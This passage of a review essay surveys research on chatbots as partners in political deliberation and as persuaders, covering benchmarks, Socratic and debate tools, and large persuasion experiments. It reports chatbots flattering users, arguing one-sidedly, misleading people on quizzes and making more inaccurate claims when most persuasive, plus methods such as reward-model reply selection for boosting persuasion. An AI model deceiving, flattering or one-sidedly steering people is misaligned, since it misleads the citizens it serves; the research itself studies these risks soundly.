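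This is good evidence that the chatbots weren't pushing people in arbitrary directions, but weaker evidence that people reasoned well. A p-value shows how surprising a link would be if only chance were at work, not how strong the link is. The test also uses averages. Ruth, Omar, Lena and Carl would each add the same two points to support for the bus tax, and all four would count in the chatbot's favour if a deliberative poll had also raised support. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt accept that a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side.

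The six models had very similar effects. They differed significantly on only one of the 12 topics, emissions targets, and that difference disappeared once Hewitt and colleagues corrected for running 12 tests. This fits the prediction that people's final views should depend very little on whose chatbot they use, though models that share a slant would also have similar effects. Participants rated DeepSeek V3.1 as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and GPT-5 lower than the other models on most counts, but these ratings apparently had little to do with how the conversations changed their views.

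### The same average with a different spread

Suppose five voters rate the bus tax 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and then deliberate. Here are two ways it could go.

| | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 1.4 |
| After, drawn together | 5, 5, 6, 7, 7 | 6 | 0.9 |
| After, spread out | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 2.8 |

The standard deviation measures how far ratings typically lie from their mean. To calculate it, one squares each rating's distance from the mean, averages the squares and takes the square root. The mean rises by one point in both cases, so comparing averages would not show that the voters nearly agree in one case and are at opposite ends of the scale in the other.

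Something like this happened in DeliberationBench, on a much smaller scale. The standard deviation fell by 0.13 in the original polls but rose after the conversations, by 0.11 on the political proposals and 0.10 on the AI ones. The rise was statistically significant (p < 0.01) but did not differ significantly from the control group (p = 0.07), so discussing the topic may not have caused it.

A second measure of distance is the partisan gap, the difference between the average Democrat's rating and the average Republican's. In Dallas, support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 7.05 to 4.72 among Republicans and from 3.30 to 2.39 among Democrats. Republicans moved further, so the gap shrank from 3.75 points to 2.33. Across the proposals in DeliberationBench, the polls had reduced the gap by an average of 0.31 points (p = 0.02), while the conversations barely changed it (+0.03, p = 0.71).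 The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is somewhat less secure. Neither measure shows how certain people are, or how far each person stands from the midpoint of the scale.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain the difference, but they didn't test this. The difference could also arise because Republicans and Democrats met each other in the polls, whereas participants in the experiment talked only with a chatbot.

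Goyal and colleagues analysed a poll that Meta held in four countries in 2023, whose American participants supplied the AI half of DeliberationBench. The variance of opinions (the square of the standard deviation) fell by a median of 9.3% among those who deliberated, but it also fell by 5.8% in a control group that only answered the questions twice. Much of the narrowing might therefore have happened without any discussion. In a similar poll across 32 countries in 2022, opinions were more spread out after deliberation on 39% of the questions, so a wider spread is not, by itself, a sign that people failed to deliberate.

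Even together, the mean and spread of ratings may not show how individual opinions changed. The ratings 5, 5, 6, 7 and 7 could come from everyone moving up slightly in the same order as before, or from the strongest opponent becoming a supporter while a supporter developed doubts. Goyal and colleagues distinguish these cases with Kendall's τ, which takes every pair of participants and subtracts the share of pairs that swapped order from the share that kept it. A value of 1 means that every pair kept its order. In the 2023 poll, the median τ was 0.33 among deliberators and 0.39 in the control group, and τ was lower among deliberators on 93% of the questions. Careless answers also change the order, which explains why the control group's τ is so far below 1. The extra reordering among deliberators suggests that some of them had reconsidered their views. Kendall's τ would be a useful addition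 to DeliberationBench, which reports averages, spread and the partisan gap.

### Are deliberative polls a good standard?

Hewitt and colleagues list several limits of their approach. Nobody can choose a poll's briefing materials from a completely neutral position. The method comes from Western liberal democracy, and all of their data come from the United States. Polls also go out of date, and the researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. A chatbot might also sometimes do better than a poll, for instance by supplying a fact that the poll's participants never heard, and this would lower its score on the benchmark.

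For these reasons, Kroner Dale and colleagues don't want developers to train models to match the polls. They say that a correlation of zero or below would be the warning sign, but that a perfect correlation isn't the goal. They also have to assume that a different random sample of citizens would have shifted in roughly the same way.

The most important assumption behind judging chatbots by deliberative polls is that opinions in these polls change mostly because of good influences such as information and reflection. Critics doubted this long before anyone proposed the comparison. The legal scholar Sunstein (2000) argued that as a group polarises, its members become reluctant to mention information that contradicts the emerging consensus. The political scientist Arthur Lupia wrote in *The problems of deliberative polls*, a series of comments on a European poll, that deliberation can inflame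 stereotypes and amplify inequality, because gender and class affect who interrupts and who defers. Lupia also noted that many people who are invited decline to take part.

The design of the polls addresses some of these concerns. Balanced briefings give participants opposing arguments, and confidential questionnaires let them disagree with their group. In Dallas, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. But even a fair moderator can't completely prevent people from deferring to whoever sounds most educated. If such deference caused part of a poll's shift in opinion, a chatbot that didn't reproduce that part would score worse because it had avoided a distortion.

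Lupia also objects that the polls' advocates assume the resulting opinions are better. One could test this by checking whether participants become better at politically relevant tasks, whether newspapers would have helped them as much, and whether their new opinions last for weeks or months compared with a control group's. The same tests would work equally well for chatbots.

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, ran the last of these tests on the Dallas participants. They combined answers on the 26 most polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the average fell from 4.34 before the weekend to 3.17 just after it, then rose to 4.01 by the following July. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then fell to 4.34. Compared with the control group, participants seemed to show no long-term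 change in their policy opinions overall, though they still voted differently.

Fishkin and colleagues reply that a poll is meant to show what the public thinks just after considering an issue properly, before memories fade and people return to their usual friends and media. That is a reasonable defence of using a poll to advise a government, but a less convincing one of using it as a standard for influencing individuals. Judging opinions by whether the procedure was fair favours those people held as they left Dallas, while judging them by whether people endorse them over time favours those they held in July. Hewitt and colleagues measured opinions only right after the conversations, so we don't know whether the changes they found also fade.

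## Whether questioning and challenge improve reasoning

DeliberationBench compares people's ratings before and after a conversation, which can't show whether their reasons improved. Researchers have to look at what people know and how well they argue, and then work out which part of the conversation caused any change.

A deliberative partner can ask for reasons, present the opposing case or supply information. These probably have different effects. Questions may show voters that they have fewer reasons for their views than they thought. The opposing case gives them objections to answer, and information can correct a mistake that arguing alone would not reveal. Ordinary conversations with chatbots mix all three, so when a conversation helps, it is hard to tell which was responsible.

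### One claim in three modes

Researchers at the University of Chicago and the Australian National University have built CivicChats, a website that keeps these activities mostly separate. *CivicChats* describes how users choose a measure on their state's ballot and then a question-and-answer, argumentative or reflective mode. They can record their position as yes, no or undecided and update it as they go. The chatbot has vetted material from Ballotpedia, an online reference work on American elections, and can search the web.

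Suppose a voter writes, "I'm for the bus tax because everyone pays sales tax, so it's fair." The three modes might respond like this:

- **Question-and-answer** explains what the measure does and what the main considerations are, without favouring a side. It might work out the cost for two households. One earns $30,000 a year and spends $15,000 of it on taxable goods, so at half a cent on the dollar it would pay $75. The other earns $200,000, spends $50,000 on taxable goods and would pay $250. The richer household pays more dollars but half as large a share of its income (0.125% instead of 0.25%).
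- **Argumentative** gives strong arguments against the user's position. It might use the same figures to argue that a tax can be unfair even if everyone pays it, and add that parking charges would put the cost on the drivers who cause the traffic.
- **Reflective** asks which values are behind the user's reaction, what the position depends on and what would change it. It might ask whether "fair" means that everyone pays the same rate, that everyone pays the same share of their income, or that people pay according to how much they ride the bus.

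After using the question-and-answer mode, this voter knows who would pay what but may not have considered what they mean by fairness. The reflective mode prompts them to consider it, but they could decide that fairness means everyone pays the same share of their income and still not know that the bus tax fails that test. The argumentative mode might raise both points, but it presents only one side of the debate, so it works well only if the voter already knows the other side.

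The team also built CivicEval, in which a separate model reads whole conversations and scores the chatbot against checklists. According to the University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?*, the checklists cover whether the chatbot is even-handed, challenges the user appropriately and avoids sycophancy. The standards depend on the mode. A question-and-answer reply with four arguments for the bus tax and one against it should lose marks for balance. An argumentative reply is supposed to be one-sided, but it should be open about disagreeing, and it fails to challenge the voter if it calls their point excellent and drops the subject. The chatbot should also avoid leading questions, such as "Don't you think it's cruel to tax the poor?"

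A chatbot could pass all of these checks without improving anyone's reasoning, so the team is studying that question separately by comparing the three modes with alternatives that don't involve a chatbot. The researchers will assess how well voters understand a ballot measure and its tradeoffs, how confident they are and how well they justify their position, both initially and a month later. Because the study tests each mode separately, it could show which of them helps.

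A general-purpose chatbot will question people if instructed to. Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, asked ChatGPT how a child could convince their parents to buy a new smartphone. It listed persuasive tactics without asking why the child wanted the phone. The researchers then told several LLMs to play four "parrots", which question the user's assumptions, rebut arguments, offer alternatives and point out fallacies. With these instructions, the models began by asking for reasons. When the child answered that all their friends had new phones, one model identified this as an appeal to popularity. This is a single example from early 2025, though, and the CivicChats team warns that behaviour produced by instructions alone is often fragile.

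### Asking for reasons

The most direct evidence on questioning comes from *Beyond argumentation*, a working paper that José Ramón Enríquez of Stanford University released in October 2025. It reports two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants, conducted on deliberation.io, an online platform for public debate. In July 2025, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and its partners announced that Washington, D.C. would be the first American city to use the platform.

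In the first experiment, participants considered whether people with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy guns. Braley and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, registered what is evidently the plan for this experiment, since the platform, the question and the main conditions are the same. It describes five groups:

| Group | What participants did | What a comparison with the Socratic group tests |
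|---|---|---|
| Socratic dialogue | Answered an LLM's open-ended questions about their argument | |
| Reflective writing | Wrote four or five sentences supporting their view, without AI | Whether questions add anything to thinking alone |
| Emotional regulation | Talked with an LLM about their feelings on the issue and how to manage them | Whether people just need to calm down |
| Grammar correction | Got help from an LLM with their language but not their reasoning | Whether using any AI has the same effect |
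| Waiting | Waited two minutes for a page to load | Whether the passing of time is enough |

The Socratic LLM gave no opinions or answers of its own. Participants marked their position on a slider from −5 to +5. People and an LLM scored each participant's main comment from 0 to 6 for clarity, coherence and depth. The plan also included offering some participants a bonus for thoughtful arguments, to test whether money would be as effective as questions.

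People who started with extreme positions moderated them more after the Socratic dialogue than after the reflective writing, the emotional exercise or the grammar correction. The second experiment compared only Socratic dialogue and grammar correction, but on three issues: abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID requirements. Again, people with extreme positions moved their slider ratings towards the middle. They also endorsed fewer extreme comments and donated more across party lines. The effect was largest for abortion, the issue on which the parties had agreed most to begin with.

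However, the participants' arguments did not improve. Enríquez analysed the transcripts and found that people moderated their views because they considered other perspectives more. This fits poorly with the usual theory that deliberation works by improving people's reasons. It also fits poorly with Mercier and Sperber's theory, because the LLM had only asked people for arguments on their own side. One possible explanation is that spelling out a reason makes it easier to see how somebody could reject it.

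Questioning may still improve arguments. A Socratic dialogue took about two minutes, which is very little time to learn to argue better. Braley and colleagues estimated that 1,500 participants would let them detect a difference of roughly 0.3 to 0.55 points on the six-point scale, so they could easily have missed a smaller improvement. The scale may also be measuring the wrong thing. Someone who has just begun to see the other side might understand the issue better but write a more hesitant comment that is no clearer or more coherent.

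Moderating one's views isn't in itself better reasoning, so it matters who moderated. The people who moderated most had little confidence in their position at first, were easily swayed by cues from political elites and rarely interacted with people from the other party. Their lack of contact with the other party fits the prediction that an AI interlocutor would help people with few opponents in daily life the most. But their low confidence and responsiveness to elite cues suggest that the method works best on people who are easy to influence. When an LLM keeps asking for more, people may take it as a hint that their answer so far isn't good enough. Participants felt equally in control in all the conditions, which is reassuring, but people don't always notice what has influenced them.

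Chatbots can also use questions to persuade. Argyle and colleagues (2025) tested four ways for an AI to argue against people's political attitudes. In one, the AI interacted with people to get them to think harder. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), this chatbot asked reflective questions meant to lead people to convince themselves. All four methods changed attitudes, but the interactive one did little better than a single generic message. This suggests that back-and-forth adds little when the aim is to move opinion in a chosen direction. Changes in attitude don't show whether it adds more to people's understanding.

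### Arguing the other side

Some researchers would not accept moderation as a goal. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, point out that a person who moves from 7 to 4 on an immigration scale after talking to an AI may have reconsidered, but may also have got tired or deferred to a chatbot that sounded authoritative. They focus on radical moral disagreements, such as those over abortion or war, where people start from incompatible values and their position is part of who they are. These issues often have no sensible middle ground, so the researchers think a chatbot should help people understand what they value and where exactly they disagree with others.

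Their prototype, CONSIDER, has five stages:

1. The user picks a topic and narrows it to something concrete, for example whether a rich country should admit everyone who flees a particular war.
2. An LLM asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly. It writes a summary, which the user can correct. Suppose the user would admit everyone, because where a person is born is a matter of luck.
3. A separate LLM writes a profile of a realistic opponent, with core values, commitments that are not negotiable, specific claims and a main reason for rejecting the user's view. This opponent might believe that a state owes more to its own citizens than to anyone else.
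4. Another LLM argues with the user from that profile. It also asks questions and tries to separate disputes about facts, such as whether refugees lower local wages, from conflicts between values, such as whether citizens should come first.
5. More LLMs analyse the transcript. They list points of agreement and disagreement, show which moral concerns came up, and assess how far the user admitted uncertainty and took counterarguments seriously.

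The profile in the third stage addresses a familiar weakness of chatbots. An LLM that makes up its opposing position during the conversation may gradually adapt it to what the user says, or just reverse the user's claims. Writing the position down first gives the LLM something stable to defend. This should bring it closer to the opponent Mill wanted, although it still doesn't believe the position.

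Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026 and discussed what could go wrong, but nobody has yet tested its effects on users. One risk is that people whose identity is under attack will hold their position more firmly. Another is that users will treat the conversation as a contest, especially if the LLM never concedes a point. But an LLM that concedes too easily provides little challenge, so it is hard to decide how readily it should concede. CONSIDER also can't look anything up, so the LLM can question a user's false claim but can't check it. A user could debate the bus tax at length without learning that it has no end date.

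Some evidence suggests that challenge doesn't have to entrench people. In experiments by Hruschka and Appel (2026), Americans who had talked with a chatbot that argued against them held less extreme views than those who had talked with one about a non-political topic. When the chatbot also accepted other views and asked questions, people were more willing to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. Recognising those limits is closer to better reasoning than changing position is, and the finding supports combining questions with objections, as CONSIDER does in its fourth stage.

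*Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) lets users hear from real people who hold opposing views. An AI interviewed 90 Americans from across the political spectrum about the minimum wage and about whether companies should favour domestic job applicants over foreign ones. Users write a policy on one of these topics, and an LLM predicts from the interviews how much each person would support it. The predictions matched the interviewees' votes on the original proposals 82% of the time. Users can click on a person's avatar to hear 60 to 90 seconds of them explaining their experiences and reasons in their own voice. Users then revise the policy and see how the predicted support changes.

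The researchers tested this with 44 university students. Some used the full version, which included the recordings, while a control group could see how support changed but not who the people were or what they thought. The policies with the most support earned a $50 bonus. Students who had the recordings felt they understood other people's perspectives better (an average of 5.60, compared with 4.72), and their policies acknowledged other perspectives more often (0.59 compared with 0.31, on a scale from 0 to 1). But their policies were hardly better justified, scoring 0.54 out of 2 compared with 0.46 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62).

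Enríquez also found more attention to other perspectives but no clear improvement in argument. Neither of Agora's two findings is very strong. With only 44 students, the researchers could have missed a real improvement in justification. The higher score for attention to other perspectives may partly reflect that students had just listened to a struggling worker or an employer and had those concerns ready to mention.

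Both groups' policies ended up with about 70 to 75% predicted support, but students in the control group, who couldn't find out why people disagreed, tended to adjust numbers and wording until support went up. One of them described "trying to convolute the statement". A student with the recordings first tried to get the highest score, then switched to looking for an understanding between the two sides. If a chatbot only shows people how popular their opinion is, they may learn to phrase it better without thinking harder about it.

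### Supplying information

Information is the easiest of the three to test, because questions about facts have right answers. *BallotBot* reports an experiment by Ash, Galletta and Opocher with 1,463 California voters in October 2024, shortly before the state voted on raising the minimum wage, expanding rent control and increasing penalties for some drug and theft crimes. Each participant considered one of these measures. Half could ask questions of BallotBot, a chatbot that ran on a small OpenAI model and drew its answers from the official voter guide. The control group had the guide on screen. Both groups had access to the same material, so this is close to the comparison between a chatbot and a leaflet.

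Participants answered five multiple-choice questions with their source in front of them and earned 20 cents for each correct answer. BallotBot made no difference on basic questions, which the first page or two of the guide answered. On in-depth questions, whose answers were further into the guide, the control group got 75.7% right, while BallotBot users scored 13.7 percentage points higher and took about seven seconds less per question.

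People using BallotBot were also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer on the in-depth questions. Ash and colleagues take this to mean that voters judged their own knowledge better. But wrong answers fell by a similar proportion, so there may just have been fewer of them to be confident about.

BallotBot seems to have made people more curious as well. At the start, participants had written down questions whose answers would help them decide how to vote. When they could later look for an answer without being paid, BallotBot users spent 80% longer searching than the control group, though they were no more likely to find one. About 12% of them also clicked through to information about the other measures, compared with 7% of the control group. The experiment found no clear effect on whether or how people said they voted, but the estimates for voting yes were imprecise.

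These are good results for a chatbot as a reference tool, but BallotBot answered from a reliable document on a narrow subject. A general-purpose chatbot searching the web for information on a county bus tax may have much worse material. BallotBot also wasn't designed to challenge anyone, so the experiment can't show what questions or objections would have added.

### After the chatbot is gone

People can perform better with a chatbot without becoming better reasoners. A voter who gets a quiz question right because BallotBot found the answer may not remember the answer the next day. Someone who lets a chatbot write all their replies to objections could even get worse at answering objections themselves. To find out whether people's own reasoning has improved, researchers have to test them again without the chatbot.

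In their second survey, about a week later, Ash and colleagues asked the 1,169 people who came back three more questions, this time without BallotBot or the guide. The two groups did equally well, so the earlier advantage on the in-depth questions had not turned into lasting knowledge. Participants also explained how they intended to vote, and GPT-4 rated each explanation from 1 to 10 for how well it justified the decision, how clear the reasoning was and how it used evidence. These ratings, which agreed fairly well with those of two human readers, did not differ between the groups either.

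This result concerns politics directly, and part of it concerns reasoning as well as memory. It gives no sign that using BallotBot harmed people's ability to explain themselves, compared with reading the guide. But most participants used the chatbot only briefly. Ash and colleagues let participants keep their source during the week, but only about one in seven went back to it. If relying on chatbots weakens reasoning, that would probably take months of regular use. The experiment also had no control group without a source, so it can't show whether either group learned more than people who had neither.

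Among those who did go back, more frequent users of BallotBot scored higher on the second quiz, while more frequent users of the guide wrote better explanations of their vote. Perhaps a chatbot that delivers facts one at a time helps people remember them, and reading a guide with arguments and rebuttals helps people build an argument. However, Ash and colleagues assigned the source at random but let people decide how much to use it, so the most diligent readers may already have been better at explaining themselves.

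The Stanford experiments also included a follow-up after a month. Only some of the effects of Socratic dialogue had lasted, and there was hardly any change on issues that participants hadn't discussed. This is disappointing for anyone who hopes to teach a general skill. Lara's assistant was meant to become unnecessary, which would require users to start asking themselves its questions on new topics. A voter who learned to do this while discussing abortion should also have thought differently about handguns. Participants seem more likely to have reconsidered one issue than to have acquired a habit, although a conversation of a few minutes may be too short to create one.

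CONSIDER gives users some protection against the LLM determining what they think, because they have to confirm its summary of their beliefs. But Hohnen-Ford and colleagues worry that after enough sessions, users may start to describe their values in the system's words without noticing. They also worry that arguing with an LLM might replace the conversations with people that CONSIDER is meant to prepare users for.

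One way to limit reliance on AI is to keep it out of the early stages. *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* (de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) proposes a procedure for people about to join a group discussion. First, each person works out a position alone. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes, is useful here because it gives people a case they are motivated to defend. Next, an LLM helps them express the case more clearly and find evidence for it, flattering them a little to keep them invested. Then it raises likely objections so that they can prepare for the discussion.

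The last stage, the group itself, is essential. De Jong and colleagues think LLMs make poor opponents because they have no beliefs or stakes and people tend to defer to them, so the procedure leaves the real criticism to other people. This is a sensible use of Mercier and Sperber's theory, but nobody has tested the procedure. It also carries a risk for citizens who use a chatbot alone at home. They may stop after the LLM has strengthened their case, which is the most pleasant step, and be left with a more polished version of their original opinion that nobody has challenged.

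## How far conversations with AI change beliefs, and by what means

Most of the chatbots described so far had no conclusion to argue for. Opinions move further when researchers assign a chatbot a side to argue. These experiments show how much a deliberative partner could influence people if it, or the company running it, were trying to persuade them.

### How far opinions move

The largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 LLMs on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with statements about one issue. A chatbot then argued for a stance the researchers had chosen, and the participant rated the statements again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants would have been paid if they had stopped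 after two exchanges.

The researchers measured persuasion by comparing the average final rating with that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. If support for the bus tax averages 50 in the control group and 59 among voters who talked with a pro-tax chatbot, the effect is nine percentage points. Everyone might have moved a little, or a few people a long way, so this doesn't mean that 9% of voters changed sides.

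Conversations with the chatbot shifted opinions by an average of 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with its stance. DeliberationBench found much smaller shifts with models that were not instructed to persuade.

Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants only read a 200-word persuasive message written by the model. These messages moved people 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote them and 6.9 points when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models moved people 2.94 and 3.60 points further, so a short text achieved about two-thirds of what a conversation did. The additional effect may not all come from the back-and-forth, since a conversation also contains far more text. In the smaller experiments by Argyle and colleagues, interaction had no clear advantage.

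When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after they had talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. That was about three points, which is a lot for one short conversation.

People's opinions of famous politicians are harder to shift. Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that campaigned for candidates in three national elections, as reported in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of advertisements tested in the previous two elections. In Canada and Poland in 2025, chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points.

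Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that effects also reached double digits in a Massachusetts experiment on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. This is the closest case to the bus tax. Voters have probably heard few arguments about such a measure, so a chatbot has more to tell them. In the US election experiment, about a third of the effect remained after a month. Science News reports in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that the chatbots seldom changed how Americans planned to vote. People can feel more warmly about an opponent and still vote for their own candidate.

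### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models, their training and their instructions, and estimated what each contributed.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used in training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of the same size | 3.50 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
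| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (commercial models) | 0.63 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Information about the user | 0.43 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but later training could matter more. The two versions of GPT-4o differed only in the further training OpenAI gave them. Their gap in persuasiveness was larger than the 3.19 points the researchers estimated for a hundredfold increase in computing power.

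The researchers trained the second model in the table, a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's belief. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model chose one. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about six points to nine, matching the older GPT-4o. A campaign therefore doesn't need a leading AI company's cooperation to get a persuasive chatbot. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations made no clear difference.

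Personalisation added surprisingly little to the chatbots' persuasive effect, never more than one point. Some chatbots received the user's initial rating and reasons, and others also had details such as age, gender and party. These experiments therefore give little support to Koralus's worry about influence tailored to each person. But every chatbot could respond to what people typed, so even the "non-personalised" conversations were partly tailored.

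The researchers also gave the models different rhetorical strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the user's moral values. Providing lots of facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, in which the chatbot first draws out the user's views and listens to them, is the strategy most like a deliberative partner's, but it did worse than the plain instruction.

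### More facts, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation to see why the instruction to use facts worked. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation with this instruction and fewer than ten without it. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between all the versions they tested.

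This is strong evidence that factual claims matter, but the relationship doesn't always hold. Instructions that produce more claims may also change a chatbot's tone or reply length. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave newer models the same instruction and found no overall benefit in their first experiment. The instruction made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. However, Waldron reports that chatbots in the election experiments became far less persuasive when Lin and colleagues stopped them from using facts.

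Most of the claims were true. Hackenburg and colleagues had an LLM with web search check 466,769 of them, and it rated 81% as accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But the most persuasive settings were less accurate:

- When the newer GPT-4o had instructions to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.
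- The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 points lower.
- The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 if they had initially disagreed. These chatbots made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% were inaccurate, whereas the average chatbot made 5.6 claims and 16% were inaccurate.

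By these averages, someone talking to one of the most persuasive chatbots would hear six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, and also about three times as many accurate ones.

David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News that if a chatbot needs enough facts, "you eventually are going to run out of good ones". On this account, chatbots make false claims as a result of trying to say more, and those claims don't persuade better than true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one model to make things up. It became no more persuasive, but the test was weak because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Comparing all the versions gives better evidence. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, having more false ones did not make a chatbot more persuasive.

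In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, even though Lin and colleagues had told them to stay factual. Such an instruction therefore doesn't guarantee that chatbots will argue equally accurately for both sides.

### Chatbots against human persuaders

People also select facts and make mistakes, so it matters whether chatbots persuade better than people do. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested this with a quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Participants answered ten two-option questions while a persuader argued for one of the options in a chat window. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned a bonus for succeeding. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right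 or wrong answer.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No persuader | 70.2% |
| Person arguing for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% |
| Person arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |

Claude was better than the human persuaders at both helping and misleading people, possibly because it used more words such as "completely" and "totally", which were associated with greater success. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no clear overall advantage over the human persuaders.

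Claude's advantage over people also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by roughly a point with each question, mainly when Claude was arguing for wrong answers. After participants had firmly rejected one of its wrong answers, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time rather than 72.6%. People may learn to distrust a chatbot they have caught misleading them, but catching it is easier with trivia than with claims about the effects of a sales tax.

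The human persuaders in the quiz were online workers, who may not have been very persuasive. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat about a non-political topic, while online workers moved them by 4.7. The AI's effect was 4.6 points larger than the debaters'.

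The debaters took a minute and a half to write each reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and practised against the AI. It still beat them by 4.1 points, but when the researchers limited it to human speed and about 51 words per reply, its advantage disappeared. This is better evidence than a count of claims because the researchers changed the amount of text directly. However, the limit cut words of every kind, so it doesn't prove that facts gave the AI its advantage.

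Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with campaign videos in an experiment on whether immigrants who are in the US illegally should qualify for lower, in-state college tuition. Chatbots raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points, and a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. The video lasted about a minute at most, while the typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words. As with the debaters, part of the AI's advantage may be that it says more.

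The results of these contests vary, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation between studies to context. The chatbots' advantage over debaters applies to typed conversations, where speed matters a lot.

### Is persuasion by facts harmless?

One could take these findings as good news. Changing minds by exploiting people's personalities would be manipulation, but personalisation adds little to chatbots' influence, which seems to come mostly from facts and evidence. Someone who changes their mind after learning something relevant is doing what deliberation requires.

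The best evidence for this view comes from research on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 argue with people about conspiracy theories they believed. According to Liu and colleagues, the conversations durably reduced belief in a wide range of them, including that the moon landings were faked. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine such trials. Waldron describes a follow-up in which the arguments still worked when people believed they were talking to a human expert, so their effect doesn't depend on a special trust in AI.

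This success has limits. AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, according to other research cited in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study. And almost all the evidence about the moon landings is on one side, as in Mill's example of geometry, so a chatbot that presents many true facts about them will lead people to the truth. The bus tax is different because there are true facts on both sides.

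Suppose there are 20 equally important facts about the tax, ten for it and ten against. One chatbot tells a group of voters eight of the facts in favour, and another tells a similar group eight of the facts against. If each fact moves opinion by 0.3 points, roughly the average that Hackenburg and colleagues found, the groups end up 4.8 points apart. Both chatbots would pass a fact-check, and they differ only in which facts they left out.

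The election experiments show the same problem. Lin and colleagues assigned chatbots to candidates at random, and people moved towards whichever candidate their chatbot supported. Some of this movement may have been healthy, since Trump voters may have needed to hear more about Harris's policies and Harris voters more about Trump's. But a chatbot designed to promote a candidate isn't designed to stop once someone has a balanced picture. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants moved even though they knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so knowing a chatbot's aim isn't enough to solve the problem.

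In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle writes that the better argument can win only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A chatbot arguing one side doesn't provide that, however accurate it is, but two opposing chatbots might if they were equally accurate and people listened to both.

The number of facts is another problem, because nobody can check 22 claims during a nine-minute conversation. Some people may weigh them and find the case stronger than they thought. Others may conclude that the case must have some merit because the chatbot has so much to say, or give up, as Carl did. To tell these reactions apart, researchers would have to ask people which facts changed their minds, then see how they respond when they learn that some were false or that the chatbot left others out.

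### Same facts, different framing

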